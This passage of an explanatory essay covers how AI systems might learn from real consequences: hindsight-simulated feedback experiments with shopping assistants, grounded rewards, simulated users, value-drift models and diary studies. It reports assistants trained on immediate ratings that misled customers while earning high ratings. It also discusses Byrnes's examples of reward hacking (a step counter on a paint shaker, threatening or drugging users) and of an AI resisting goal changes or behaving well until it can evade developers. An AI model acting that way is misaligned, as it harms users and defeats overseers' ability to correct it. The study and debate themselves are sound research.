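Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much of the future an evaluator needs to see. If R now stands for everything that follows in the long run, and the evaluator sees N steps of it, the probability that they prefer A to B lies between the two values of

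σ(β(R(A) − R(B) ± γᴺ⁺¹D / (1 − γ)))

where D is the difference between the best and worst possible reward in a single step. The last term shrinks as N grows, so with enough hindsight the evaluator chooses almost as if they had seen everything.

How much hindsight is enough depends heavily on how much weight later months get. If each month counts 10 percent less than the one before, a year of hindsight misses at most 25 percent of the difference the future could make. If each month counts only 1 percent less, a year could miss up to 88 percent. A year might be long enough to judge a television but far too short to judge how someone chose to spend his old age.

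The theorem assumes that rewards have upper and lower limits and that evaluators choose according to the formula for σ. It also assumes that θ stays the same, which is a serious restriction for questions about values. If a companion has changed what a resident wants, the resident will judge the results by his new preferences and may endorse the change in hindsight.

### What happened with shoppers

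In the main experiments, small language models acted as shopping assistants, restaurant guides or course advisers. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the evaluator and the world model. Each customer chose among three options with eight features each, but only the assistant could see all the features. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and tested the results on 1,200 new cases.

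Training on immediate feedback made the assistants popular but harmful. With one version of Llama-2-7B, the average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71, which means customers would have done better by buying nothing. When the feedback came from an evaluator who had learned how the purchase turned out, the rating was 0.41 and utility rose to 0.18. The assistant was then helping customers on average, though utility was still far below the maximum of 1.

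The researchers then tested another model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the assistant about the products and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated the assistant straight away, and again after the buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
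| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. What the assistants learned from simulated customers also carried over to real ones.

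Some of the benefit carried over to other subjects. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original Llama-3-8B had an average score of 0.44. The average was 0.50 after training on shopping with simulated hindsight, and 0.43 after training with immediate feedback.

But the study tested honesty about easily established facts. The researchers told participants what to want, so nobody could discover that 8K resolution was not worth having. Participants also never lived with the television they chose, since the consequence was a message telling them whether they had chosen correctly.

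### Who decides what the consequences are?

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a world model can be wrong, but argue that its errors do little harm. The errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer, they argue, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading the customer. To test this, they replaced the large world model with the assistant's own much smaller model, and utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

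This is a good answer to the worry about deception but a weaker one to the worry about bad advice, because the world model's errors can favor one kind of advice over another even if they don't depend on the conversation. Suppose a resident asks his companion whether to give up his weekly card game, which tires him. If the world model predicts that old people feel better when they rest, it will simulate a pleasant year without cards. The evaluator will approve, and training will make the companion recommend giving up such games more often. Random errors would mostly cancel out over thousands of residents, but this error pushes in the same direction every time, so more training only strengthens the companion's bias toward recommending rest.

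Simulated hindsight therefore bases feedback on the model's forecast instead of the resident's mistaken one. In the shopping task, the world model only had to determine whether a product had a certain feature. For the card game, it has to predict what the resident will do with his free evenings, whom he will stop seeing and how he will feel about it. Like a synthetic survey respondent, it relies only on past writing. A simulation of John Stuart Mill's youth based on his father's theory of education would not have included his breakdown.

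The simulated evaluator introduces its own errors, because a model is an imperfect substitute for a particular person. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave models examples of an individual evaluator's judgments and had them predict that person's other judgments. The models scored 0.48 on harmlessness and 0.51 on helpfulness. Models without the examples scored 0.45 and 0.50, and choosing at random scored 0.33. *TellOnce* (2026) compared a simulated user with five AI researchers who were correcting a coding assistant. The simulated user identified the preference behind a researcher's correction 67 percent of the time.

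Learning from experience may be especially hard to simulate. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had models play students with a specific misconception. A real student should respond better to an explanation that addresses the misconception than to one that doesn't. The simulated students gave up their wrong answers about equally often either way, and the stronger models tended to drop the role and solve the problem afresh. A simulated resident could fail in a similar way if the model generates what seems like a sensible reaction to a lonely year instead of the reaction that resident would have.

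Developers can reduce these errors by checking simulations against real people. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a method that simulates a user from a written profile, compares the result with a real conversation and revises the profile where the two differ. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses 4,000 real conversations to check whether simulated users criticize an assistant when real users do. Both methods could make simulated conversations more realistic, but neither checks what happened to the users afterwards, which a world model for the card game would need to get right.

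### Rewards from the world

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, want AI systems to learn from the real consequences of their actions. In their 2025 chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they expect future systems to learn mainly this way. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes this as a move beyond learning only from human data.

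Silver and Sutton propose basing rewards on "grounded signals", which are measurable quantities in the world, such as exam results, costs, hunger or hours of sleep. The user states a goal, and a neural network combines the relevant signals into a single reward. It might use heart rate, sleep and step count for "improve my fitness", and Spanish exam results for "help me learn Spanish". Users would also report how satisfied they were, and developers would use those reports to adjust how the network chooses and combines the signals.

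This has an advantage over simulated hindsight because the signals depend on what actually happens. For example, a step counter won't record a walk that a resident never took, even if a companion has talked him into feeling fit.

It may be able to produce the steps in other ways, though. Suppose that before the companions arrived, residents either walked to a friend's house for an hour or stayed at home. Anyone who compared them would have found that those who took more steps were happier, and might have chosen steps as a measure of well-being. A companion that earns its reward from steps has more options (the numbers are invented):

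| How the hour goes | Steps recorded | Change in well-being |
|---|---|---|
| The resident stays at home | 200 | 0 |
| He walks to a friend's house and talks | 2,500 | +3 |
| He paces his hallway while the companion cheers him on | 5,000 | −1, because his knees hurt and he misses his friend |
| Someone straps the step counter to a machine that shakes paint | 20,000 | 0 |

In the first two rows, steps track well-being perfectly because residents have only one reason to walk a long way. Once the companion looks for other ways to raise the count, it finds some that leave out the friend, and the residents with the most steps are no longer the happiest. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The same thing happened to ratings in the shopping experiment.

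The paint shaker example comes from Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning systems. He used it in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to Silver and Sutton. In his other examples, an AI with enough power could raise its fitness reward by threatening to kill users unless they exercise, or its sleep reward by drugging them.

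More signals would help with the simpler tricks. A heart-rate monitor would show that nobody was walking while the paint shaker ran. Silver and Sutton's reward network could also take account of what the user meant by "fitness", and they expect users' reports to expose mistakes. But a resident delighted with 5,000 steps a day may report high satisfaction. The developers would then learn to give steps more weight, and immediate approval would again determine which consequences count.

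Byrnes also argues that good behavior under a reward doesn't guarantee that an AI has the intended goal. A system that plans ahead usually relies on a learned estimate of how good its plans are, and this estimate can differ from the reward used to train it. He compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be highly rewarding. That is admirable in a person, but an AI that did the same might resist its developers' attempts to change its goals.

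Developers currently handle such problems by training a system, watching what it does, and changing the reward if they don't like the result. Byrnes thinks this will keep working until a system can foresee that its developers may intervene and plan around them. It might then behave well until it had a chance to do otherwise. He doesn't expect kindness to prevent this, because an AI trained on exam results or step counts would lack the innate social drives that make people care about one another. It could learn exactly what a resident feels and treat that only as information to use.

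He thinks today's language models are less worrying because they get most of their behavior from imitating human writing. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he predicts that failures like the paint-shaker one will return in force with the next type of AI, because developers will write rewards in code rather than ordinary language.

Byrnes is persuasive that a gap can open between a measure and what people want from it, since this requires only an AI that is good at raising the measure. His prediction of deception and indifference is more speculative, because it depends on future systems learning almost everything from rewards and on nobody finding a reward that makes an AI care about people. A reward network that understands language might close more of the gap than hand-written code would, but the AI could still find cases that the network scores wrongly.

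The town can use grounded signals without settling that dispute. If the companions earn rewards for residents' steps, the council can separately record how often residents see their friends and how many complain of sore knees. If steps rise while these other measures stay flat or get worse, step count is probably no longer a good measure.

### Learning only from what people used to want

An AI can also fail to learn from consequences because it follows its user too faithfully. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, described earlier, only the person learns from the environment. The AI estimates the person's values by averaging their past ones, so its influence pulls the person back towards what they used to think.

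This can keep people's values from adapting after a sudden change. In one simulation, the researchers abruptly changed which values would serve people best. When AI influence was weak (α = 0.1), people's values were badly mismatched at first but soon adapted. The mismatch persisted under strong influence (α = 0.5). This was an example of the trust trap, because people kept using their AI as much as before.

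The obvious remedy is to have the AI update its picture faster, by raising λ. The formulas given earlier for steady change show how much this would help. With α at 0.1, and with people learning from the environment at a rate w of 0.05, the gaps settle at these multiples of v, the speed of change:

| Rate at which the AI updates, λ | Gap between person and AI | Gap between person and environment |
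|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10v | 40v |
| 0.5 | 2v | 24v |
| 1 | 1v | 22v |
| No AI | – | 20v |

Faster updating removes most of the drag that the AI causes, but it can't shrink the person's gap below 20v, which comes from their own slowness to learn. The gap between person and AI shrinks much further, so it remains a poor guide to how well the person is doing. Tomašev and colleagues warn that very rapid updates could make the AI's behavior swing back and forth.

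An AI that updates faster also adopts bad changes as readily as good ones. The model assumes that the environment always moves in a direction people ought to follow, and the researchers acknowledge that this is sometimes false. If a society were abandoning its protections for human rights, an AI that kept reminding people of their earlier values might help. In the town, a companion that remembered that a resident used to enjoy Sundays with his son could be more useful than one that had adjusted to his new indifference.

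The researchers also consider an AI that reduces its influence whenever a person's values are far from what the environment requires. In their simulation, this frees people to adapt, especially if the AI also speeds up its own learning. But this requires measuring how far off the person's values are, and the researchers say that in practice developers would have to rely on indirect signs. The remedy therefore depends on already having a reliable way to learn from consequences.

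Adding one term to the model shows what such a way would be worth. Suppose the AI learns from the environment too, at a rate μ:

dM/dt = λ(V − M) + μ(E − M)

The gap between person and environment then settles at v(α + λ + μ) / (αμ + w(λ + μ)). With α and λ both at 0.1, the gap is 40v if the AI learns nothing from consequences (μ = 0), 20v if μ is 0.05, and 15v if μ is 0.1. The person does exactly as well as with no AI when μ equals w, so the AI helps people keep up only if it learns from consequences faster than they do.

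The AI must also judge the consequences correctly. Suppose conditions have stopped changing, but the AI misjudges the consequences by a fixed amount, as a world model might if it overestimated the benefits of rest. The person's own experience then corrects only part of the error. With μ at 0.05 and the other values unchanged, 40 percent of the AI's error remains permanently in the person's values. If α rises to 0.5, the figure is 77 percent.

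These results hold only within a very simple model, in which values are points in space and everyone learns the same way. Still, they suggest an AI that learns from consequences could either be better than one that learns only from its user or spread its own mistakes more effectively.

### Asking people afterwards

Developers can check whether an AI is reading the consequences correctly by asking the people who lived through them. In *Towards Experience-Centered AI*, Gautam, Chandra and colleagues (2025) propose doing this throughout development. Their framework treats lived experience as something people interpret in retrospect, in a particular context and with feeling. People with relevant experience would help define the problem, choose and label the data, and test the system. After release, developers would keep learning from diaries, community reports and researchers who observe how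 people use the system.

The case for involving such people early is strong, because they may notice that developers are solving the wrong problem. A developer might try to give residents more conversation when what they miss is being useful to somebody. But Gautam and colleagues support their framework by reinterpreting other researchers' studies, and leave large-scale testing to future work.

Some of those studies are also only loosely about lived experience. One tested AMIE, a medical AI that specialists rated above primary care physicians on 28 of 32 criteria. The patients were actors, who could judge whether the AI was polite and clear but would never find out whether its advice made them better. Another study examined automatic grading in a programming course with 600 students. When the grader told students they had done well, they were less likely to read its detailed comments. This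 is a useful warning about approval, since good news made people less likely to discover a mistake, but the researchers learned it from students' behavior rather than their own accounts.

Diaries are a more direct way to collect experience. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked 12 people who used language models for research to keep a "misalignment diary" for two weeks. Whenever an AI's response didn't fit the situation, participants wrote down what they had asked for, what had gone wrong, what they did about it and how it ended. They then met in three-hour workshops to discuss which of their values had been at stake and imagine tools that would help.

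The diaries contained problems that a simple rating would have hidden. One participant asked broadly for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another wanted to protect people in crisis by leaving them out of a mental health study, and the AI objected that this did not fit her approach. The proposed tools included a map of where an answer's sources come from and a daily limit on use. Some participants thought it was sometimes right not to use the AI at all. Training on ratings can't easily represent that option, because people who stop using a system also stop rating it.

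A sample of twelve people from the researchers' own academic networks can't show how common these problems are. Nobody built the tools, so we don't know whether they would help. Diaries can help researchers decide what to measure, but they are less suited to measuring it because they record only what people notice. A resident whose companion flatters him, for example, may have nothing to write down.

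The town's developer could combine these methods so that each makes up for a weakness in another. Diaries and interviews would suggest which consequences matter, simulations could screen large amounts of advice cheaply, and follow-up interviews with real residents would show when to stop trusting the simulations. Suppose a simulation predicts that 80 percent of residents who give up a tiring activity on their companion's advice will be glad six months later. The developer follows 300 such residents and finds that only 50 percent are glad. In a sample that size, chance would rarely move the result by more than 6 percentage points, so the simulation is clearly wrong about this kind of advice, and the developer should stop using it for that purpose.

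As in the town's trial, the developer would have to include residents who dropped out, here by giving up their companions. It should also ask each resident what he does with the time now. A resident who says he is glad he gave up cards might have found something he likes better, or he might have stopped expecting anyone to call.
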